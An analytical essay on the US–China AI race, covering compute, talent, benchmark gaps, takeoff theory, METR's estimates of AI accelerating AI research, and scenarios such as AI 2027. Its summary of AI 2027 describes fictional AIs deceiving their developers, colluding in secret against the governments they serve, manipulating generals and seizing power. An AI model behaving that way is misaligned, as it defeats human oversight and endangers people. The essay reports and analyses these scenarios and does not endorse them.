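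Followers gain most from training on the output of a stronger model, usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. If Anthropic is right, some of the most useful data for Chinese developers has come from an American chatbot, which is nearly the reverse of what Lee expected. Distillation is a poor way to overtake a leader, and American companies can stop it by not releasing their best models.

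It is less certain whether China's shortage of compute will last. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese chips were improving on many measures but that major bottlenecks remained. In June 2026, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. So a Chinese company can now train a competitive model without Nvidia, but one model doesn't show that China can make enough chips for all its developers.

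Lee had assumed that compute mattered only up to a threshold, which both countries would reach. The commissioners were much closer to right when they warned that only a few big companies and powerful states might be able to afford cutting-edge AI. They deserve more credit for seeing the problem than for their recommendations, since they had advised against sweeping controls on the chips themselves.

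### Talent and adoption

In 2018 Ding counted 78,700 AI experts in the United States and 39,200 in China. Nearly half of those in the United States had more than ten years' experience, compared with a quarter of those in China. Lee had doubted that China could catch up among the very best researchers.

Recent figures show a closer contest. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), a report on Stanford University's AI Index, credits China with 41 per cent of top research papers. American organisations still produced more notable models, 50 to China's 30. Rogelberg's *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (2026) reports that the same index found the flow of AI experts into the United States was slowing to a trickle.

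American companies still pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also finds that the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Yet experts consulted for PolitiFact's *Trump says the US leads China by a lot in AI* gave China the advantage in both talent and electricity. These findings can all be true if the United States keeps most of the Chinese researchers who come, but fewer are coming. Lee was right that the best people wanted to work in the United States, but he probably shouldn't have assumed that this would continue.

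Adoption is harder to compare, because the available figures measure popularity with software developers more than use in offices and factories. Most Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reported that by March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest such family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Gul notes that models from the phone maker Xiaomi reached nearly a fifth of all traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But Epoch AI cautions that most Claude users probably do not access it through OpenRouter, so OpenRouter's rankings make Chinese models look more dominant than they are.

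China's government wants wide adoption of AI. Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology, testified to a House committee in April 2026 that Beijing's goal was to put AI to work in manufacturing, health care and government services, not to reach AGI. Ding is sceptical about the results, and in *China's AI Implementation Gap* he points to China's limited adoption of earlier information technologies and to regulatory obstacles. Lee had assumed that China's many ambitious entrepreneurs would spread AI quickly, but his evidence came mostly from consumer apps, where they did.

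### How Lee's scores turned out

Nobody has measured the outcomes of Lee's four waves on his own scale, so any comparison with his scores for 2023 has to be rough.

| Wave | Lee's forecast for 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | China somewhat ahead | Doubtful: TikTok succeeded abroad, but the year's most important new consumer product was ChatGPT |
| Business AI | United States well ahead | Held |
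| Perception AI | China far ahead | Plausible for face recognition in public places, unproven for the rest |
| Autonomous AI | Level | Too early for cars, which rarely drove themselves in either country; China ahead in factory robots |

The forecast for business AI has the clearest support, some of it from Lee. VentureBeat's *Kai-Fu Lee's brutal assessment* reports that he told a conference in October 2025 that the United States would keep a substantial lead in companies' use of AI and in advanced research, while China would come to dominate consumer applications and robot manufacturing within years. His forecast for internet AI was at best early by his own account, since he was still predicting Chinese dominance of consumer applications two years after it was due.

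Lee's overall forecast depended heavily on self-driving cars. McAfee wrote that these seemed "to be receding" because they failed in snow and heavy rain, and a mistake on the road does far more harm than a bad film recommendation. McAfee was right about the timetable. Even in 2026, robots succeeded at only 12 per cent of the real-world tasks reported in Stanford's index. China installs more industrial robots than the United States, but this supports Lee's view of its manufacturing strength more than the dates he predicted.

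Lee's statements about the overall gap moved a great deal:

- In January 2019 Stanford reported that he thought China had taken the lead (Snyder's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?*).
- In May 2024 he said that China was still waiting for its "ChatGPT moment", according to Fortune's *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* (2024).
- In March 2025, after DeepSeek's success, he told Reuters that China had been six to nine months behind in everything, but was now perhaps three months behind in some areas and ahead in others, such as infrastructure software (Free Malaysia Today's *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025)).

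Lee was partly answering different questions. In 2019 he was talking about putting AI to use, and by 2025 he was comparing language models, which his own company also made. But this change of subject is a problem for his book, which had argued that the age of discovery was over. The new design behind language models and the later reasoning models were further discoveries, and Google and OpenAI made most of them. His cautious aside that the United States would probably lead any second breakthrough has held up better than his main forecast.

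### The gap in 2026

The strongest public models in late 2026 are American. Gul describes the frontier as a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the frontier. Estimates of the gap still vary widely, mostly because people measure different things.

Some estimates give the gap in months. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to about the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It also reported that the best open-weight models from any country were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 model was about eight months behind the leading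 models in the spring.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. V4 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the public tests that developers like to report. It solved 97 per cent of one set of mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 solved them all. But on a software test that CAISI had kept private, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 has a more than 90 per cent chance of solving a task that V4 has an even chance of solving. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but it committed to its tests before it saw the results, and developers cannot train for questions they have never seen.

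Others give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Stanford's index put it at 2.7 per cent in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October the state-owned China Daily put it at about 3 per cent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). The figures in months are more informative, because two models that both score near the top of a test must have similar scores, even if one can do difficult work that the other can't.

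These estimates of the gap are not exact either. Companies release models in jumps, so the gap shrinks with a Chinese release and grows with an American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, shows that the answer also depends on whether a Chinese model is compared with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026, shortly after its release, but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). British and American government testers had already found it well below the newest frontier models at hacking tasks, in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*,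 warned that the lag could reach nine months, and blamed export controls, China's immature chips and a crackdown on distillation. All these comparisons cover only released models, and a laboratory may have a better one that it has not released.

Toner, Xiao and Ding have therefore been right so far that China would not surge ahead. The word "illusion" in their title has held up less well, because Chinese models follow the leading ones within months, often at a lower price.

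The commission's forecast is harder to judge. It said in 2021 that China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change, so the forecast runs until 2031. The trends did change, partly because Washington restricted chips, and nobody can know how China would have done otherwise. But the commission misjudged how each country would compete. It underrated American private investment in AI, which has since reached $285.9 billion in a year. It also saw China's effort as centrally directed, but Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including a food delivery company and one that began as a hedge fund's side project. CAISI had noted the growing number of capable Chinese developers in November 2025. Having so many makes China less vulnerable to one company's failure, but it may also spread the country's scarce chips across many more developers than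 in the United States.

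## Does the first to reach advanced AI win a lasting prize?

In late 2026 the best Chinese AI models were some months behind the best American ones. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave a reason why such a short lead might be decisive. If machines start improving themselves fast enough, whoever is ahead at the time could stay ahead for good. By contrast, Jeffrey Ding, whose index had put China well behind in 2018, argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power by spreading an important technology through their economies over decades, and that inventing it first matters much less.

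### How a lead of months could become permanent

Bostrom called the skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system "optimization power", and the difficulty of improving it "recalcitrance". Then:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

At first, people supply nearly all the effort to improve an AI system. After a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort available for the next. If the system's contribution grows in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it further) stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If improvements also get easier, it grows even faster. But if they get harder quickly enough, progress can slow even with very intelligent machines working on it.

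The climb from human-level AI to superintelligence is called the "takeoff". Bostrom called it fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades or longer. A rival six months behind the leader would have no chance to respond during a takeoff that lasts a week, but plenty of time to copy the leader during one that lasts thirty years. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to that part of Bostrom's book, calls this one of the book's most controversial arguments and disagrees with it.

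To gain the permanent dominance that Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a country would need more than speed. It would also have to stop rivals from stealing the system or working out how it was built. It would need to keep some of its progress secret, because a government that sees a rival about to win may sabotage the project or attack. Its leaders would have to be willing to use the advantage against everyone else. They would also have to be able to control the system, because otherwise no country would win anything.

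Many people object that a slower takeoff would leave several competitors close together. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, replied with an analogy to the Industrial Revolution. If AI brings something similar, but 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years of industrial progress would take between four months and three years, and an army thirty years behind its enemy usually loses. A weakness of this argument is that copying might speed up too. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew one of his key arguments as "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version.

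The US commission's claim of "significant first-mover advantages" was much weaker than Bostrom's. It could be true if the leader wins customers, attracts the best engineers and sets technical standards for a few years before others catch up. Such a lead would justify spending money to be first, but not risking a war, which a government might consider if it believed that coming second meant permanent subjection.

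### Ding's case for diffusion

Ding argues against a common account of how great powers rise, in which a country dominates a new, fast-growing industry, takes most of the profits while the technology is young, and turns its wealth into power. He thinks this account fits the evidence badly for general-purpose technologies, whose largest benefits come late and are spread over many industries. The winner is therefore the country that adopts them most widely. In his view, wide adoption depends more on having many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology than on having a few brilliant scientists.

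One of his cases is the rise of the United States between 1870 and 1914, when it overtook Britain as the leading economy. By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, output per person was about 23 per cent lower in the United States than in Britain in 1870. By 1913 it was 8 per cent higher than in Britain and 45 per cent higher than in Germany. On the common account, Germany should have done best, because German companies made nearly 90 per cent of the world's synthetic dyes on the eve of the First World War, and German scientists had won 14 Nobel Prizes by the end of 1914, against two for American citizens.

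Ding's explanation is machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal to precise shapes. British engineers had invented many of them, but American manufacturers used them to make interchangeable parts, first for guns and then for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. By about 1907, American factories used roughly twice as much machinery per worker as British or German ones. Ding credits this partly to education. An 1862 law gave states federal land to fund colleges that taught agriculture and the "mechanic arts". These colleges and other technical schools trained many mechanical engineers. Engineering associations also agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts, so a method developed in one industry could work in another.

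He also rules out electricity as the cause, because most of the gain from it came after the United States had passed Britain. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. By 1929 they supplied more than three-quarters. To benefit from electricity, factory owners had to replace a central steam engine and its belts with a motor on each machine, and then rearrange the building.

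The case is good evidence that a country can lead in science and in a high-profile new industry without becoming the leading economy. It is weaker evidence that machine tools made the difference, because the United States also had cheap land, abundant coal and iron, and a huge domestic market. Ding's other main cases are Britain's early industrialisation and Japan's failure to overtake the United States in the computer age, so he generalises from very few examples.

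*Engines of Power* (2021), which Ding wrote with Allan Dafoe, applies similar reasoning to military power rather than economic growth, using electricity as its main case. It argues that general-purpose technologies affect military strength broadly and after a delay, and that they favor armies backed by strong civilian industry. On this view, a country whose laboratory builds the best model gains little military strength until thousands of suppliers and officers know how to use the model.

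### Could self-improving AI be an exception?

People used machine tools to make better ones, but they had to design the new tools themselves. An AI system that can do research could improve its own design. It might also remove the shortage of engineers that slowed the spread of earlier technologies. If a company can run a million copies of a competent engineer, it doesn't have to wait for colleges to train more engineers, so adoption that once took forty years might take five.

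Ding's approach offers a partial answer. Factory owners took decades to benefit from electricity because they had to replace buildings and reorganise work. Adopting advanced AI would also take time, because concrete still has to set and hospitals and regulators still have to accept the changes it proposes. If AI makes its own adoption easier, that would also help a country six months behind.

This answer works well for hospitals and factories, but less well if a handful of people could use an advanced system to disable a rival's power grid or find its missile submarines, because neither would require wide adoption. So the disagreement is largely about whether a state can gain power from advanced AI through a few narrow projects or only by using it across its whole economy.

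### What the American nuclear monopoly allowed

The United States once had a monopoly on the atomic bomb, a technology with a narrow use, but it lasted about four years. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs gave Washington little control over Moscow. In 1946 the Soviet government rejected an American plan for an international agency to own dangerous nuclear materials. Czechoslovakia's communists seized power with Soviet backing in February 1948, and Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman had food and coal flown into the city. He also sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but these planes could not carry atomic bombs.

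Truman had few atomic bombs with which to threaten the Soviet Union. The United States had nine at the end of 1946 and about 50 two years later, by its government's declassified count, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening Moscow with war unless it accepted international control. But most Americans did not want another war, and Truman did not try it.

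The United States also could not stop the Soviet Union from copying its bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, passed its design to Soviet agents, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. In September 1949, weeks after the first Soviet test, CIA analysts still thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953.

The US nuclear monopoly lasted four years, much longer than any lead in AI today, so it is strong evidence that being first doesn't automatically bring domination. Bostrom discussed the case in *Superintelligence*. He thought a machine pursuing its own goals might lack the doubts and scruples that held people back. A superintelligence might also make more bombs, catch spies and plan a campaign, none of which a bomb could do. So the practical obstacles might disappear, but the political ones would remain as long as people were in charge.

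Cold War governments came to rely on forces that could survive an attack, so that neither side could win by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) drew on that history in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, arguing that an all-out race, driven by belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage, would itself seriously endanger American security. They wanted a more resilient AI ecosystem to help deter conflict. A country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to attack the leader.

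### How belief in the prize affects advice

The RAND Corporation has tested how people respond to the possibility of such a prize. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants had to advise the president in a discussion led by someone playing the national security adviser.

The exercise had two turns. In the first, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announced that it had reached what it considered AGI and asked for direct government support.

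Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Much of this advice depended on whether an AGI breakthrough gave its owner a durable advantage, so participants also wanted the government to be able to find that out quickly.

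Girven, writing for the project that runs these exercises, called them part of a "growing empirical base" on how people reason about AGI. But they are evidence about advisers, not about AGI itself. Predd and colleagues did not assign beliefs at random, so people who were already hawkish about China may have been readier to believe in a first-mover advantage. It is just as plausible that believing in the advantage made people more hawkish, and both may be true.

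Not all American advisers assume that coming second would be final. CNAS (2026) recommended an exercise to test when the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also advised the government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Planning to steal it makes sense only if the loser would still have time to catch up, so CNAS can't be sure that the first AGI would be decisive.

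### Does China seek the same prize?

Beijing's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for its "AI+" initiative, which covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The guidelines set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Two months later, the Communist Party's leaders issued recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), calling for full implementation of AI+ and for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications.

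This is much closer to Ding's theory than to Bostrom's, although Ding doubts that China will be good at adopting AI widely. The language is competitive, but a country can hold the commanding heights in factory software without dominating anyone. The analyst Kyle Chan's testimony that Beijing wanted adoption more than AGI fits these documents well.

Some evidence does suggest that China is pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators usually render this as AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which might include a good chatbot. SCSP pointed out in January 2025 that the United States had no named equivalent of the two Beijing institutes pursuing AGI. One of them, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, concentrates on cognitive science and neuroscience,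 which looks more like a long-term scientific bet than a crash programme.

The heads of Chinese companies are much more direct about AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was Alibaba's primary objective, and the company promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. That September, Wu called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence.

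Wanting AGI is still different from wanting a decisive strategic advantage. Liang argued in the same interview that keeping a disruptive technology closed protects a company only briefly, and both DeepSeek and Alibaba release open-weight models. A government that expected the first AGI to decide who rules the world would be unlikely to allow those releases. Beijing could change its mind, and it could hide a programme, but the shortage of advanced chips that would hold the programme back would be harder to hide. On the public evidence, some Chinese executives are racing to AGI, while their government is mainly trying to put AI to use.

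### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Bostrom's argument depends on AI doing much of the work of improving AI. That was speculation in 2014, but by autumn 2026 three leading American developers had produced evidence about it.

The most detailed estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI development comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included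 other developers' models.

A doubling overall would mean that researchers are getting much more than twice as much done, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

| What speeds up | By how much | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall capabilities | 2 times | METR's central estimate |
| Better algorithms | 2.5 to 3 times | Compute grows no faster than before, so algorithms must account for the whole increase |
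| Researchers' work, at the start | 4 to 9 times | Experiments need compute as well as labour |
| Researchers' work, by late 2026 | Perhaps 10 times | The easiest improvements are gone |

If algorithms had supplied half of the earlier progress, for example, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra then assumed that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so the labour needed is the square of the speed-up in algorithms. To allow for uncertainty, she squared a range of 2 to 3. Her last step is Bostrom's recalcitrance in another form, since AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to her estimate, but people are not very good at judging how much a tool helps them.

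Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the extrapolation assumes that AI's growing contribution will outrun the growing difficulty, which is the point in dispute. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Bostrom's crossover had therefore probably not happened.

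Some of the secrecy that a decisive lead requires already exists, at least for a few months at a time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that someone looking only at public models, and not at unreleased ones, could see a single jump instead of a lasting change of pace.

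OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that the company had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Its agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. But people still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. Such uneven performance can delay a whole project, because the work that AI does badly takes up a growing share of researchers'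 time.

Google DeepMind has given mixed evidence on whether AI is speeding up its progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found no significant speed-up, although AI was writing most of the company's production code. The next month Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is well short of AI doing the research alone. The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, but it may already have been out of date.

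All three companies know most about tasks with clear answers. When METR asked models to design new AI tests for its own staff, the staff judged none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study next is closer to that exercise than to fixing code. If AI stays poor at it, people will remain the bottleneck and the takeoff will be slower than Cotra extrapolated.

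### What would settle the question

A doubling of pace fits both a takeoff and a one-time gain from a very good tool. To tell them apart, evaluators would have to repeat METR's assessment every few months and compare how much more research AI was doing with how much faster models were improving. If each further increase in AI's contribution produced as much acceleration as the one before, Bostrom's argument would look much stronger. If the pace levelled off while agents did more and more of the work, recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further improvements, would be rising fast enough to offset their added effort.

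The value of being first also depends on whether the lead grows. If two companies both double their pace and stay seven months apart, the gap between them contains twice as much progress as before. Followers could offset this by copying faster. The outcome may depend on compute, because a country with more chips can run more AI systems that do research. A fair test of whether the lead is growing would compare the companies' best internal models, but no outside body can now do this for both American and Chinese companies.

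Even a widening gap would not show that the leader could dominate its rivals. The earliest evidence of whether it could will probably come from hacking, where an attacker needs no factories and a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within days. If a laboratory a few months ahead could break into a rival state's most important systems and stay there despite that state's best efforts to remove it, a short lead would matter far more than Ding's theory implies. Evidence for his theory would take much longer to gather, since he would look for it in twenty years of productivity figures.

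## What the AGI scenarios of 2024 and 2025 took from the earlier writing

By 2024 some forecasters expected the contest for a decisive lead in AI to come within a few years. Between June 2024 and April 2025, Leopold Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project each described such a race between the United States and China, and a congressional commission urged the United States to win it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that neither country would let the other win.

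### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, bases his argument on superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best people. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay on China in his *Situational Awareness* series, he predicts that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. He illustrates the effect of a technological lead with the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves very quickly.

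The coalition had spent years building its weapons and training soldiers to use them, so the war shows the value of a lead in equipment an army already has. A laboratory would still have to turn its lead into weapons, and Jeffrey Ding's work on diffusion suggests this takes time.

Aschenbrenner ranked China's best models with those of second-tier American companies, but he thought China could catch up by building more and stealing the rest. In the previous ten years, China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He estimated that Huawei's AI chips gave two to three times less performance for the money than Nvidia's, but thought a government could afford the difference. He also thought someone could explain the key algorithms in an hour-long call.

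Leopold Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories to protect their secrets far better and doubts that they can do so alone. In "The Project," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presents this as a forecast but also recommends it, calling it the only sane option.

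The United States would offer China a deal only once it was clear that China had lost. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on its own AI.

### A call for a Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body that advises Congress on China, separate from the AI commission that Schmidt chaired. On 19 November 2024 it published 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. The commissioners defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain.

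The Manhattan Project-style AI initiative that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed was closer to ordinary defence procurement than to the army's secret wartime programme. The commissioners wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give the work priority. One commenter pointed out these provisions in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), an online discussion of the commission's report.

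The commissioners offered little evidence that China was close to AGI. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the report describes the two countries as "neck and neck", but this refers to critical technologies in general, and the report adds that the leader varies by technology. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Ding could accept much of that, because exploiting a technology is different from inventing it.

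### Sabotage as a deterrent

Four months later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued against the commission's proposal. It described the American project as a desert compound that satellites could easily find, staffed by top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. China would have reason to stop the project because the Americans could dictate terms if they succeeded, and their AI could kill people everywhere if they lost control of it.

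Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a threatened government to sabotage its rival's AI project, and they think this threat will deter both sides from attempting such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government would begin by spying on the other side's developers. It could then secretly spoil a training run, openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre. Burying a data centre would offer little protection, because construction would take three to five times as long and spies could still get inside.

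To keep the sabotage from escalating into war, they want governments to make clear in advance what they would attack and how, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. They suggest that AI systems could do the inspecting and report only whether a site was following the rules, which would protect its secrets.

This kind of deterrence is harder to manage than nuclear deterrence because a government has to judge whether a foreign training run is dangerous enough to attack, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Even METR's evaluators, with access to Anthropic's own data, could give only a wide range for how much faster the company was improving its models. A foreign intelligence agency would probably know less, and its government could attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one.

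### *AI 2027* and its two endings

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The rivalry develops like this:

| Date in the story | DeepCent's position | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Six months behind; China has 12% of the world's AI compute | Beijing begins to nationalise AI research |
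| February 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's model Agent-2 | American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little immediate damage |
| August 2027 | Two months behind; AI speeds up its research 10 times, against 25 times at OpenBrain | The Pentagon plans strikes on data centres; China's offers of arms control lead nowhere |
| October 2027 | Still two months behind | Washington sets up a committee with OpenBrain to oversee the company |

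In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is deceiving them. Their memo leaks to the press in October, and amid the outcry the US government sets up a committee, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story branches on that decision.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. By November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's executives ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees. Each country's AI then persuades its generals that the other side is building terrifying weapons. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace that serves only themselves, and in 2030 their joint successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

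In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain soon shuts Agent-4 down and builds a model whose reasoning people can read, and loses its lead as a result. The president takes computing power from other American companies and gives it to OpenBrain, which then has five times as much as DeepCent. China considers going to war. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but agree on nothing. Then the Chinese AI, which has never cared about China, betrays its government by making a secret deal with the American AI. The two countries sign a treaty, and in 2030 a coup planned by the AIs overthrows the Chinese Communist Party.

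The authors recommend neither course, though they think slowing down is the better choice where the story divides. Even their hopeful ending is an American victory. The president rejects a compromise in favour of "We win, they lose", and a world government under obvious American control follows.

### Seven shared assumptions

The later scenarios kept the assumption that the United States and China are the two powers that matter in AI. Kai-Fu Lee expected them to take most of the gains from AI because they had the giant companies and the data. *AI 2027* has the same two leaders because of compute. In the scenario, American companies own 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 per cent, so nobody else has enough to compete. Russia tries to steal the AI model Agent-2 and fails. Aschenbrenner adds Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO countries to the American side, but only as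 members of a US-led alliance.

The later scenarios kept the idea that the US lead over China is small and could close. Schmidt's AI commission warned in 2021 that China could overtake the United States within a decade because it was organised and well funded. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* measure the gap in months and present theft as China's main way of closing it. In *AI 2027*, the gap closes only if OpenBrain slows down, and it is more likely to grow once Washington tightens its chip controls.

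The later forecasts have been more accurate on this point. *AI 2027* put DeepCent six months behind in mid-2026, and Epoch AI put the average real gap up to the end of 2025 at seven months. The scenario also has Beijing starting to merge its AI companies in mid-2026, but in reality dozens of them were still competing with one another that year.

**Being first brings a large gain.** The AI commission had claimed "significant first-mover advantages" without giving their size. Later writing described them as enormous. In the AI Futures Project's *Summary* of its scenario, the leading country gains a decisive technological and military advantage by default, so the race must end in war, a deal or "effective surrender". Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote that the advantage might last for years or indefinitely. This is Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, held by a country. In *Superintelligence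 Strategy*, however, a government that seeks this advantage is sabotaged before it can gain it.

**The state takes charge of the companies.** In 2021 the commissioners wanted government money and leadership but expected companies and universities to keep doing most of the work, whereas Aschenbrenner expects the state to be in command. The commissioners wanted the government involved because they doubted that companies could afford to keep up with China, and that doubt turned out to be wrong. Aschenbrenner argues instead that companies cannot keep out Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should control something powerful enough to overthrow a government. His argument has held up better because it does not depend on how much private money there is.

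In *AI 2027*, the American government gets involved in stages, first through a contract, then a joint committee, and finally a forced merger of the companies' computing power. China nationalises its research much earlier, and the concentrated effort this allows is its only advantage.

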